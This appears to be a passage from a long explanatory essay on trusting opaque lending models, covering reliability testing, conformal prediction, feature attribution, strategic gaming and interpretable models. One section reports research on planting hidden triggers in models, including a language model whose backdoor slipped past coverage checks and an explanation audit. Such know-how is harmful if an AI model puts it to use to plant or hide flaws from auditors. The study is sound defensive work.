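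Continuing to find and fix faults does not help much either. In one program that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that often cause failures first, leaving the rare ones hidden. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to run the program for a long time again before they can trust it. A bank or plant that retrains its network every few months has a similar problem, because the old network's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

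These arguments apply to any system too complex for anyone to rule out design faults by reading it, whether or not it is a neural network. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate such extreme reliability by statistical testing.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a month in use, but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of a million years. They thought this would rarely help with the control systems they had in mind, partly because testers must also check whether each answer is right.

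That exception covers some failures in lending but not others. The bank could run 30 million pairs of applications that differ only in the name and have a program check every pair. If the decisions matched in every pair, that would limit this kind of failure to one in ten million, provided the applications resembled real ones. The bank can't test predictions of repayment this way, because no amount of computing can show whether a borrower will repay.

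Operators of hazardous plants can sometimes do without such extreme figures. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate protective equipment has to provide the rest of the plant's safety. Engineers can also prove certain properties of a neural controller mathematically, but the proof applies to a description of the plant, which may differ from the real one.

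### Conformal prediction

A bank may care less about rare disasters than about how far to trust each prediction. Neural networks often come with a confidence figure, but it can be badly wrong. Conformal prediction corrects the figure using past cases, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the method needs no assumptions about the model.

Suppose Ana's bank also uses a network to estimate what a house will sell for, and wants a price range that is right 90% of the time. The most common version of the method works like this:

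1. The bank sets aside 999 recent sales that the network never saw in training. These are the calibration cases.
2. It runs the network on each house and records the error, which is the gap between the estimate and the actual price.
3. It sorts the 999 errors from smallest to largest and takes the 900th, which happens to be $24,000.
4. The network estimates that a new house will sell for $300,000, so the bank reports a range of $276,000 to $324,000.

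The bank takes the 900th error because of a counting argument. Once the new house sells, there will be 1,000 errors, including its own. If the new house is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the range contains the price.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the general recipe. With n calibration cases and an acceptable miss rate of α, the bank takes the error in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Leaving ties aside, the guarantee is then

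1 − α ≤ P(the range contains the true value) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 999 cases and α = 0.1, the probability lies between 90% and 90.1%. The method also works for categories, where it gives a list of possible answers instead of a range. If the list for a loan contains both "will repay" and "will default", the officer knows that the network's prediction is not enough to rule out either outcome at the chosen level of confidence.

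The guarantee holds even if the network is terrible. If the network guessed prices at random, its errors on the calibration cases would be huge, and the bank would report that a house will sell for between $50,000 and $900,000. The method shows how uncertain an opaque model's predictions are, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

### Whom the 90% leaves out

The 90% is an average over both the new cases and the possible sets of calibration cases. A bank has only one such set, and it may have been slightly lucky or unlucky in its 999 houses. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with about 1,000 calibration cases the real figure will typically lie between 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, the same formula gives a range of roughly 83% to 95%.

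The average can also hide a group for whom the method fails completely. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the predictions are always right for A and always wrong for B, the coverage is exactly 90%. In lending, B might be the self-employed. Similarly, if 95% of borrowers repay, a bank that predicts "will repay" for everyone is right 95% of the time and misses every default.

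A bank can calibrate separately for each group it has thought of, as long as it has enough cases in each. But Ana is a self-employed electrician and a first-time buyer, and the more closely a group resembles her, the fewer calibration cases it contains. She would like 90% coverage for people exactly like her. Angelopoulos and Bates report that no method can guarantee this in general, so the bank would have to assume something about how the outcomes of similar people are related.

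The counting argument also requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. A bank violates this condition if it calibrates on house sales from before a crash and then predicts prices after the crash. The condition also fails for loans if the bank calibrates only on people it approved, because the guarantee then does not extend to the applicants it used to refuse.

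Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, measured how quickly coverage can decay. They trained a simple model on messages from Telegram channels reporting on the war in Ukraine to predict which ones people would forward most. With a target of 90%, coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% in May. For a similar model of Reddit posts about the climate, coverage fell from 94% in 2019 to 85% in 2023. War news probably changes faster than mortgage applications, but mortgage outcomes take much longer to become known, so a lender's calibration cases are old before it can use them.

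Some versions of conformal prediction adjust for distribution shift by giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new ones. A bank using this method needs to know how its applicants have changed. It can compare old and new application forms, but it can't tell in advance whether people who give the same answers have become more likely to default.

### Reading behaviour from attribution scores

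Tests and calibration show how often a model is right. When Ana asks whether saving more would help her, she is asking how the model's output would change if her file changed. Banks often try to answer such questions with SHAP, the method described earlier that divides a score among an applicant's features.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP cannot be relied on for this when the model is even moderately complex. Their theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties:

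- **Completeness.** The features' scores add up to the difference between the output for this applicant and the average output. In the earlier example, 7 points for income and 13 for debts made up the 20 points between the applicant's risk and the average.
- **Linearity.** If the model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, the method scores each feature on its own contribution alone.

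SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up how strongly the output responds to each feature along a path from a reference case to the actual one.

An example with one feature shows the reason for the failure. Suppose two networks judge people on debt alone. Both put Ana's risk of default at 30% and the average applicant's at 10%, so SHAP gives her debt 20 points in each case. Paying off a little debt would lower her risk in one network but raise it in the other, which has an odd bump in its curve. Ana can't tell from the 20 points which network she is dealing with, because they compare her with the average applicant and she is asking about a small change in her own debt.

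Conversely, two networks might treat everyone with debts close to Ana's identically, yet her debt could have an attribution score of 20 points in one and 5 in the other because the networks differ on the average applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any behaviour near Ana and any attribution score, some model has both.

They state the result in terms of a test with two success rates. Sensitivity is how reliably the test detects an effect that exists, and specificity is how reliably it reports no effect when there is none. Someone who ignores the model and flips a coin gets 50% on each, and someone who always answers "yes" gets 100% and 0%. For any test that uses only the scores from a complete and linear method,

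specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than guessing.

The theorem applies only to models flexible enough to behave one way near Ana and differently elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but a simple weighted sum is not, and SHAP gives the right answer for it. The comparison group must also include some people unlike Ana, which it nearly always does. More importantly, both success rates are worst cases over all the models the bank might have, so the theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't settle whether the scores are often right for the networks that banks actually train.

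Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, one of them about credit approval. They trained ten networks on each and checked whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the true answers by changing the feature slightly and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that look only at small changes around the case did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but about as badly on images. The networks for the tabular data were small, so the results are not direct evidence about a large lender's model, but they suggest that the theorem matters in practice.

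*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) reports that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients all give importance to features that have no statistical link to the outcome. This can happen when a model uses one feature to correct another. For example, people's bank balances depend partly on how recently they were paid, so a lending model might use the application date to adjust the balance. The date then gets a high importance score, and a loan officer may wrongly conclude that people who apply late in the month are bad risks.

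In *Signal or noise?* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained networks to read heart traces, using the same data and changing only the random starting point. All the networks performed well, but their attribution maps agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.52. The networks may have worked in different ways, so the maps were not necessarily wrong. Still, if Ana's bank retrained its network, she might get a different reason for the same refusal.

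Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that a more direct method works, which is to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% of its range can move the output by more than one percentage point. If the output never changes faster than the feature does, their formula implies that five random trials will find such an effect at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows steeply when features can act together. Testing ten features at once takes roughly 20,000 runs for a similar result, which is still a small amount of work for a computer.

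This is essentially how Agarwal and colleagues found that their language models' outputs changed with the neighbourhood. The bank and its regulator can do the same, but Ana could do so only if the bank let her submit as many trial applications as she liked.

### Two models with the same test results

Changing a feature reveals a problem only if someone thinks to change that feature. Suppose the bank's application form has a box for a referral code, and the box is empty in every file the bank used for testing. If two networks are identical except that one approves anyone who enters a particular code, every test on those files will give the same result for both.

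Shakhovska and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They define a prediction-side certificate as anything one can calculate from the test cases, their true outcomes and the model's outputs on them. That includes accuracy, conformal coverage and whether the model's stated probabilities match how often things happen. They proved that for any such set of checks there can be two models with these properties:

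- Both models get exactly the same result on every check.
- Their internal workings differ by as much as one likes, measured by how strongly the output responds to each input.
- In use, one is less accurate than the other by any chosen margin below 50 percentage points.

The proof uses an input that is always zero in the test data, like the empty box. The weight on this input is zero in the sound model and large in the compromised one. In testing, that weight multiplies zero, so the two models' outputs are identical until someone fills in the box. In a small simulation, both models were 82% accurate in testing, but the compromised one fell to 41% once the input was no longer zero. A second theorem covers inputs that are almost always zero, where the test results differ slightly but may still be too close to raise suspicion.

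The theorem proves that such pairs exist, but it doesn't show how many real models have a hidden flaw of this kind, or that a model with good test results is probably compromised. Such a flaw could also be unintentional. It could involve a sensor that becomes active only in an emergency, which matters more for a power plant than for a bank.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting the difference requires access to the model's internal structure. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it considers only checks on the original test cases. An auditor who can run the model on invented applications could type something into the referral box and check the result, without looking inside the model. This is easy if the box takes one of ten codes, but hopeless if the trigger is one particular sentence in a covering letter, because there are too many sentences to try. Cryptographers have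 also shown that someone who trains a model can plant flaws that testing doesn't detect.

Looking inside a model helps most when the model is simple. An auditor reading a points scorecard would find the planted rule, a line giving 80 points for a referral code. Shakhovska and colleagues also tried their approach on the Telegram model, a weighted sum of text fragments. They planted a rare phrase in the training messages so that the model would learn to associate it with popularity. At the strongest setting, adding the phrase to unpopular messages made the model predict that they were popular 88% of the time, up from 28% without any planting. Conformal coverage stayed at about 90%. Accuracy on the validation messages rose from 73% to 89% because those messages also contained the phrase, which made the task easier.

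The pattern of weights moved further from that of a clean model as the attack grew stronger. But the drift reached only 0.18 on the researchers' scale, and they withhold approval above 0.20, so the attacked model would have passed their stability check. They also needed a clean model for comparison, which a bank that buys its network from a supplier may not have.

The method did worse on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. After the researchers planted a trigger phrase, the attack worked almost every time, but coverage on clean messages barely changed. Their explanation audit also missed the attack because they had calculated the attributions on messages without the phrase. The researchers report this as a limit of the approach, and it means that access to a large network's internals does not guarantee that a flaw will be found.

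One proposal for models that customers can't inspect is to audit them at the supplier's premises or deposit the weights with a third party. A bank could also ask who trained the network, on what data, and who was able to change that data. The answers would help the bank judge whether anyone had the opportunity to plant something that its tests would miss, though they wouldn't explain any of the network's decisions.

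## Does publishing a decision rule let people game it? Models and a field experiment

Even a bank with a simple scorecard may not want to publish it. If Ana knew that the bank gave points for five years at the same address, she could give her parents' address and raise her score without becoming more likely to repay. Gaming means changing one's measured features in this way, to get a better decision without changing what the features are supposed to measure. Gaming also makes the bank's earlier tests less useful, because the people in those tests had no reason to alter their applications.

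### A game between a lender and an applicant

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem as a game with two moves. It begins with the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. A school could in theory choose its pupils by the number of books in their homes, but parents who knew this could buy books that nobody reads.

In a lending version of the game, the lender moves first and publishes a rule f, which gives 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. An applicant whose real features are x can then present different features, y, at a cost of c(x, y) in money and trouble. She chooses the y that gives her the largest value of

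f(y) − c(x, y)

The lender sees only y, but its payoff is the probability that its decision is right for her real features, x. It knows what each change costs, so it can work out how applicants would respond to a rule before publishing it. (Hardt and colleagues score a refusal as −1, which makes approval worth 2, but 0 and 1 keep the arithmetic simple.)

Suppose a loan is worth 1 to every applicant, each point on the score costs 0.1 to fake, and the lender wants to lend to everyone with a real score of at least 60. If it publishes a cutoff of 60, someone with a real score of 55 can fake five points for 0.5 and get a loan worth 1. Faking is worthwhile for anyone up to 10 points short, assuming people who would just break even go ahead, so the lender ends up lending to everyone with a real score of 50 or more.

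The lender can correct this by publishing a cutoff of 70. People with real scores from 60 to 69 then fake their way up to 70, while people below 60 don't try because they would have to spend more than the loan is worth. The lender makes no mistakes, but some qualified applicants are worse off. An applicant with a real score of 65 has to spend 0.5 on faking, and one with exactly 60 spends the whole value of the loan. An applicant with 65 who won't fake gets no loan. None of this affects the lender's payoff in the model. Milli and colleagues (2019) called this raised bar for qualified people a social burden.

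The higher cutoff works only because everyone pays the same to fake a point. Suppose some applicants have an adviser and pay 0.05 a point, while the rest pay 0.2, so advised applicants can gain 20 points and the others only 5. With a cutoff of 70, the lender accepts advised applicants with real scores as low as 50 and refuses unadvised ones with 64. Raising the cutoff to 80 keeps out the unqualified advised applicants, but unadvised ones then need a real score of 75, so no single cutoff is right for both groups.

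Real applications have many features, which makes the best rule harder to find. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for cases where each state has a price and a change costs the difference between the two prices, as when a family with 50 books buys 50 more. They proved that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method and most computer scientists doubt there is one. They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and only a rough estimate of the spammers' costs.

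### Guessing at a hidden rule

The lender in the example might prefer to keep its cutoff at 60 and not publish it. If applicants then report their real scores, the lender makes no mistakes and nobody wastes money on faking.

Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, measure what a designer loses by giving up this kind of secrecy. Their price of transparency is a ratio:

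price of transparency = error when the rule is open and people distort their data ÷ error when the rule is hidden and people report truthfully

The error is an average squared error, so a ratio of 1.2 would mean that publishing the rule increases it by 20%. They derive a formula for the ratio when the quality being measured and people's wish to exaggerate it both follow bell curves. The model assumes that people who can't see the rule don't try to game it. The ratio therefore can't fall below 1, because nobody can estimate something better from distorted reports than from true ones.

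Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, drop that assumption. Their applicants learn roughly how a secret rule works from what happened to other people, and then game their own version of it. In Germany, a project called OpenSCHUFA collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret credit score. Ghalme and colleagues define a price of opacity, which is a difference instead of a ratio:

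price of opacity = error when people respond to their guess at the rule − error when they respond to the rule itself

When this is positive, the lender would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule. The lender in the model guards against gaming, as with the cutoff of 70, and also keeps the rule secret, hoping for extra protection.

When a lender keeps its cutoff secret, a small error in applicants' guesses can lead to many more refusals. Suppose the cutoff is 70 but applicants think it is 68. People with real scores from 58 to 67 fake a score of exactly 68, and the lender refuses them all. It also refuses people with real scores of 68 or 69, who thought they had no need to fake. The guess was wrong only about scores of 68 and 69, but everyone from 60 to 69 loses a loan they would have got under the published rule.

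| Lender's cutoff | What applicants believe | Real scores that get a loan | Lender's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, published | 60 | 50 and above | Lends to 50–59 |
| 70, published | 70 | 60 and above | None |
| 60, hidden | Nothing, so nobody fakes | 60 and above | None |
| 60, hidden | 58 | 60 and above | None |
| 60, hidden | 62 | 52 and above | Lends to 52–59 |
| 70, hidden | 68 | 70 and above | Refuses 60–69 |
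| 70, hidden | 72 | 62 and above | Refuses 60 and 61 |

A hidden cutoff of 60 works perfectly if applicants guess too low, though they still waste money on faking. If they guess too high, the lender makes almost as many bad loans as if it had published the cutoff. Ghalme and colleagues accept that the price of opacity can be negative, meaning that hiding the rule helps. But the lender usually doesn't know what applicants believe, so if it hides the rule, it can't predict what they will do.

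Ghalme and colleagues also ran simulations on a large set of real loan requests and found that the "price of opacity" could be quite large. Secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who could learn from fewer other people's results.

### Learning from one applicant after another

Lenders also revise their rules over time, and two theoretical papers suggest that keeping these changing rules secret can fail. The revisions give lenders another reason to hope that secrecy will help, because applicants who can't see the current rule would always be behind.

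Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, proved that a lender that picks its rules at random can do better by showing applicants the chosen rule before they decide what to change, even though keeping them guessing might seem safer. They compared this with telling applicants only the probability of each rule and drawing one after they respond. They measured the lender's regret, which is how many more mistakes it makes than it would have made with the best single rule. The lender can bring regret per applicant down towards zero if applicants see the rule, but if they know only the probabilities, total regret can grow in proportion to the number of applicants, however long the lender goes on learning.

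Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, looked at applicants who know every past rule but not the current one. Their applicants respond to an average of the past rules in which each earlier rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. Compared with a lender that publishes its current rule, the secretive lender's worst-case number of mistakes can rise by either of two factors:

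- **1/(1 − γ)**, which is 10 if γ is 0.9. The longer applicants' memories are, the longer they keep responding to rules that the lender has abandoned.
- **k_in**, the largest number of different real files that applicants could alter to look like the same file. An applicant who can see that nothing would get her accepted leaves her file alone, so the lender learns from her real features. One who is guessing may alter it anyway, and the lender can't tell which of the k_in files she started with.

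Shao and colleagues' results rest on the strong assumptions that a perfect rule exists, that the lender doesn't use lotteries, and that it learns the truth about every applicant after deciding, which Ana's bank does not. The k_in factor can also appear when the lender publishes its rule, if applicants with no chance of acceptance alter their files anyway, so it isn't due only to secrecy. Applicants also know all the past rules exactly, so the lender is in effect publishing late, as universities do when they release last year's cutoffs. The theorems disprove the idea that hiding a rule can only help whoever uses it, but they don't show that a typical lender would gain by publishing.

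### When a higher score is deserved

All of these models assume that applicants can change how they look to the lender but not how likely they are to repay. But Ana might raise her score by paying off her van loan, which would leave her with more money each month for the mortgage.

This changes what the lender should do. Suppose every point gained in the earlier example reflects a real improvement. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 60, people who start at 50 or more improve to 60 and become good borrowers. If it publishes 70, it loses those who start below 60. If it keeps the rule secret, people may not know what to work on.

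Most features allow both kinds of change. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, examines when a rule can encourage the effort that the person setting it wants. They point out that no rule can do so if people could get better features by putting the same effort into something else. For example, the bank may want borrowers to work overtime and pay down their debts. If it looks only at the balance on the day of the application, a borrower can spend the same hours moving debt to an account that the bank doesn't see. Giving debt more points won't help, because that rewards both activities. The bank would need a feature that working overtime improves more than moving debt does, such as average savings over the past year.

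Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people always try to raise their scores further. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead considers people who only want to be fairly sure of passing, and may not know the rule or which behaviour affects which feature. That seems closer to lending, where Ana gains nothing from being far above the cutoff.

### The experiment in Kenya

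How much accuracy a lender would lose by publishing its decision rule depends on how people respond. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this with smartphone owners in Nairobi. They reported the results in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) and published a revised analysis as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

Björkegren and colleagues chose phones because digital lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide whom to lend to. A survey from around that time estimated that 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. These lenders keep their rules secret, but secrecy doesn't always protect them. According to a Bloomberg report the researchers cite, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, worked out its rule, took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

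Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people according to what an app predicted about them. They recruited 1,557 adults, whose phones ran the app while it recorded over 1,000 features of their calls, texts, battery use and so on. Participants usually got 100 Kenyan shillings a week, about $1, for uploading their data. They could earn more through weekly challenges, whose maximum payment rose to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, during the study.

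In the first stage, some participants were paid for one particular behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, and others got a fixed amount. This showed how hard each behaviour was to fake. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. Complicated features, such as how much the length of a person's calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages. This gives some support to the view that complicated systems are harder to game, although the result concerns complicated features, not complicated formulas.

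The researchers assumed that each further change costs more than the last, so people go on changing a behaviour until the next step costs as much as it earns. This gives

change in behaviour = reward per unit ÷ cost of changing that behaviour

The standard method for predicting income produced a rule that took away 0.395 cents for each text and added 0.625 cents for each call. The estimated costs of changing behavior were 0.035 for texts and 0.480 for calls. So the model predicts that a typical participant who knew the rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week but make only about one more call.

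If everybody made the same change, it would do no harm, because the rule could subtract it. Faking causes errors because some people are better at it than others, as in the example with advisers. The researchers estimated that someone near the top of the range in this ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone near the bottom. They therefore built "strategy-robust" rules, which rely less on behaviour that is easy to fake. For income, the robust rule cut the penalty per text to about 0.1 cents, with a similar extra penalty for evening texts, and left the reward for calls almost unchanged. Easily faked behaviour can still be useful if the people a lender wants are also the ones who find it easiest to change, because the faking then helps to identify them.

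In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners or highly intelligent. The researchers chose at random whether the app used a standard or a robust rule, and whether participants could see it. Participants who couldn't see the rule learned only what the app was guessing. The others got the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

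Björkegren and colleagues then compared what they had paid each person with what they would have paid had they gone by the person's actual income, intelligence or other target. Over all the targets, the typical errors (root mean squared errors) were:

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised the error by 23%. Moving from a hidden standard rule to a disclosed robust one raised it by only 9.3%, a little more than the 8% in the 2020 version. The 9.3% estimate has a wide margin of error, from roughly 1% to 17%. It also understates the effect of disclosure, because it includes the gain from switching to a better rule. If a lender already used the robust rule in secret, disclosing it would raise the error by about 11%, from $3.71 to $4.13.

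People who couldn't see the rule often guessed wrong. Their average behaviour moved in the direction the rule penalised in 61% of the comparisons, against 26% for people who could see it, although most of these shifts were too small to distinguish from chance. Ghalme and colleagues had this sort of guessing in mind, but in this experiment it did not make hidden rules less accurate than disclosed ones.

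The percentages are a limited guide to lending. The phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in participants' incomes, and the typical errors were about as large as the average payment, so even the hidden rules were poor predictors. Disclosure might do more damage to a rule that was more accurate to begin with. The researchers also preferred targets for which the standard and robust rules differed, and they acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are easy to game. But participants had only a week to respond and could earn at most $10, while a borrower who wants a mortgage has far more time and reason to learn how to game a rule.

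Some participants also had practice, because the first stage had paid them for the same behaviour that the later rules rewarded. The online appendix that Björkegren and colleagues released in 2026 gives separate results without them. Among the remaining participants, disclosure didn't increase the error. The standard rule's error was $5.12 when the rule was hidden and $4.68 when it was disclosed, but the hidden figure is so imprecise that the difference could easily be chance.

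The researchers also used the experiment to simulate the usual alternative to publishing, which is to keep the rule secret and retrain it whenever people learn to game it. After about four rounds, the retrained rule did roughly as well as the robust rule, but then it got worse. When predicting intelligence, it ended up less accurate than if it had never been retrained.

### Who benefits from secrecy

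A lender that warns about gaming may have other reasons for keeping its rule secret. Katherine Strandburg, a law professor at New York University, recalled in NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that she and Ignacio Cofone felt the gaming argument was sometimes "being used as an excuse" to avoid debates about trade secrets and about how hard algorithms really are to explain.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game a decision rule only in a narrow range of situations. They ask how closely the measured features are tied to what the decision-maker cares about, how easily people can change those features, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions.

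The mortgage scorecard gives the most points for two years without a missed payment, which is closely tied to repayment and hard to fake. Paying off debts to get them below a third of income is a real improvement, though failing to tell the bank about a loan from a relative would be gaming. The points for address are the easiest to fake, since Ana could claim to live with her parents, and address is the weakest predictor of repayment. It is also the feature most likely to stand in for race. So the bank has the most reason to hide the address points from applicants who might game them, but an auditor would also most want to see them.

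In their 2026 article, Cofone and Strandburg shift attention from applicants to lenders. They treat public bodies and some private companies that make decisions about people as agents of the public, supposed to serve its interests but liable to put their own first. Secrecy makes that harder to notice. Cofone and Strandburg also define gaming narrowly, excluding the use of the rule to become a better borrower and changes to an application that prevent a mistaken refusal. By that definition, someone with a real score of 65 who fakes five points to reach the cutoff of 70 isn't gaming.

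They propose starting with information that gives applicants nothing to game, namely how often the system makes each kind of mistake and for which groups. If it wrongly refuses many people but makes few bad loans, or makes many more mistakes about one group than another, the law should presume that the lender has to disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. What it discloses would depend on the audience:

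- **Decision subjects**, such as Ana, can use information to improve their position or challenge a mistake, but also to game the system.
- **The public** needs to know how good the decisions are and whose interests they serve.
- **Competitors** may copy the system without sharing its cost, or may build something better.

At Ana's bank, this could mean that Ana sees the data the bank holds on her and the reasons for refusal that US law already requires it to give. The public could see error rates and a description of the training data, while the bank keeps the exact weights from competitors.

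The proposal is hard to start in lending because a bank can't tell how many of the people it refused would have repaid. A regulator might have to make the bank lend to a random sample of them before using error rates to decide what else the bank should disclose.

Defenders of secrecy can also point to what happened in Colombia, where local officials learned how the government decided who was eligible for social programmes. As Björkegren and colleagues report, Camacho and Conover found manipulation equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. The officials were a limited audience, so restricting disclosure to certain people is not necessarily safe. Applicants can also pass on what they learn, and a rule that gets out can't be made secret again. A lender may have much more to fear from one organised group that files thousands of false applications than from ordinary borrowers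 who make a few extra calls. The Kenyan experiment measured only the ordinary borrowers. (Keeping a plant's controls secret from someone who wants to damage it is a separate problem.)

This is a good reason not to publish every weight and cutoff, particularly for features that are easy to fake and hard to check. But it doesn't justify hiding error rates, the training data or what the system is trying to predict, because a fraudster can do little with them. It also doesn't justify relying on secrecy alone, since the fraudster with 30 SIM cards worked out an unpublished rule. A lender that says disclosure would do too much damage could measure how easily people can fake each feature, as Björkegren and colleagues did. Their model predicted that disclosing the robust rules would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they later observed, so a lender could estimate the damage before publishing.

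## Measured comparisons of interpretable and opaque models

A lender could publish most of a points scorecard, but it may not want to use one if a neural network makes fewer mistakes. Researchers have compared the accuracy of interpretable and opaque models on hundreds of datasets, training both on the same records and testing them on cases not used in training. The difference in accuracy depends heavily on which interpretable model they choose.

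Credit researchers usually report accuracy as an AUC, short for "area under the curve". If every borrower who defaulted is paired with every borrower who repaid, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model rated the defaulter as riskier. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC measures only the ranking, so a model can have a high AUC even if it greatly underestimates everyone's risk of default.

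### Rudin's argument and the FICO challenge

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as income or missed payments. When such data had been prepared well, she often saw no significant difference in performance between neural networks or boosted trees and much simpler models. She accepted that some high-stakes task might need an opaque model, but said she had not yet found such a task in medicine, criminal justice, energy or finance.

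*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work from more than 15 years earlier in which the statistician David Hand showed that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Rudin added that being able to read a model can make it more accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some over a century old, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. Most published comparisons miss this gain because they give every method the same finished dataset.

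Rudin's best-known case in lending is a 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. Entrants received records of people who had applied for credit secured on their homes, and had to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments and explain the predictions. The organisers expected opaque models with explanations attached, but Rudin's team submitted a model that people could read directly. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which she wrote with colleagues, later presented an even simpler model for the same problem, a single decision tree. It was right about 72% of the time, with an AUC of 0.79, comparable to the best deep learning and boosted-tree models.

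This is good evidence about one dataset. Even the best models were wrong about more than a quarter of the people, which also shows how hard the problem is. Rudin thinks this kind of unpredictability is why simple models can predict about as well as opaque ones.

### Rashomon sets

If two borrowers submit identical applications and one later falls ill and defaults, no model could have predicted from the applications which one it would be. When outcomes depend heavily on chance, many different models make about the same number of mistakes. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

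The Rashomon set is the collection of all models that do nearly as well as the best one. If L(f) is the error of model f on past cases, f* is the best model and ε is the extra error the bank will tolerate, the set is

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Suppose the best model misjudges 2,800 of 10,000 past borrowers and the bank doesn't mind 50 more mistakes. Every model that misjudges up to 2,850 is then in the set. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why a large set probably contains a simple model:

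1. Chance in the outcomes makes complicated models unreliable, because they learn accidents of the past cases that don't recur.
2. The analyst therefore has to choose from a less complicated family of models, and a larger share of that family performs about equally well.
3. If the set is large enough, it contains not only one good model but also everything within a certain distance of it.
4. Simple functions can often come close to complicated ones, so at least one of those neighbours is likely to be simple.

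For example, a model's risk estimate might follow a wavy curve as debts rise. A line with a single bend could stay close to that curve throughout, and the small gaps between them would change the decision for very few people.

The fourth step is an assumption about the problem. Suppose heavy debts are dangerous only for people with irregular incomes. No scorecard that adds separate points for debts and for income can express this, but a tree with two questions can. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), which set out the theory, therefore relies on stated assumptions to prove that simpler models exist.

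A bank can't list every possible model to see how many predict about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports a rule of thumb, which is to run several very different algorithms and see whether they perform similarly. If they do, there are probably many such models, and a simple one is worth looking for.

Finding it can still be difficult. Rudin describes the search for a good set of rules as minimising

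share of past cases misjudged + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every combination of rules would take too long, so older tree-building programs used shortcuts that often produced large or inaccurate trees. Rudin believes these trees and a habit of treating "simple" as "linear" gave interpretable models a worse reputation than they deserve. Newer programs can find the best short list of rules for some problems in under a minute.

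When a Rashomon set is large, two models in it may be equally accurate overall but produce different decisions for Ana, the electrician whose mortgage application the bank refused. In that case, the bank can't justify refusing her by pointing to its model's accuracy, because an equally accurate model would have approved her. The bank could also search the set for a model that treats groups more equally, with little or no loss of accuracy.

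### The asthma rule

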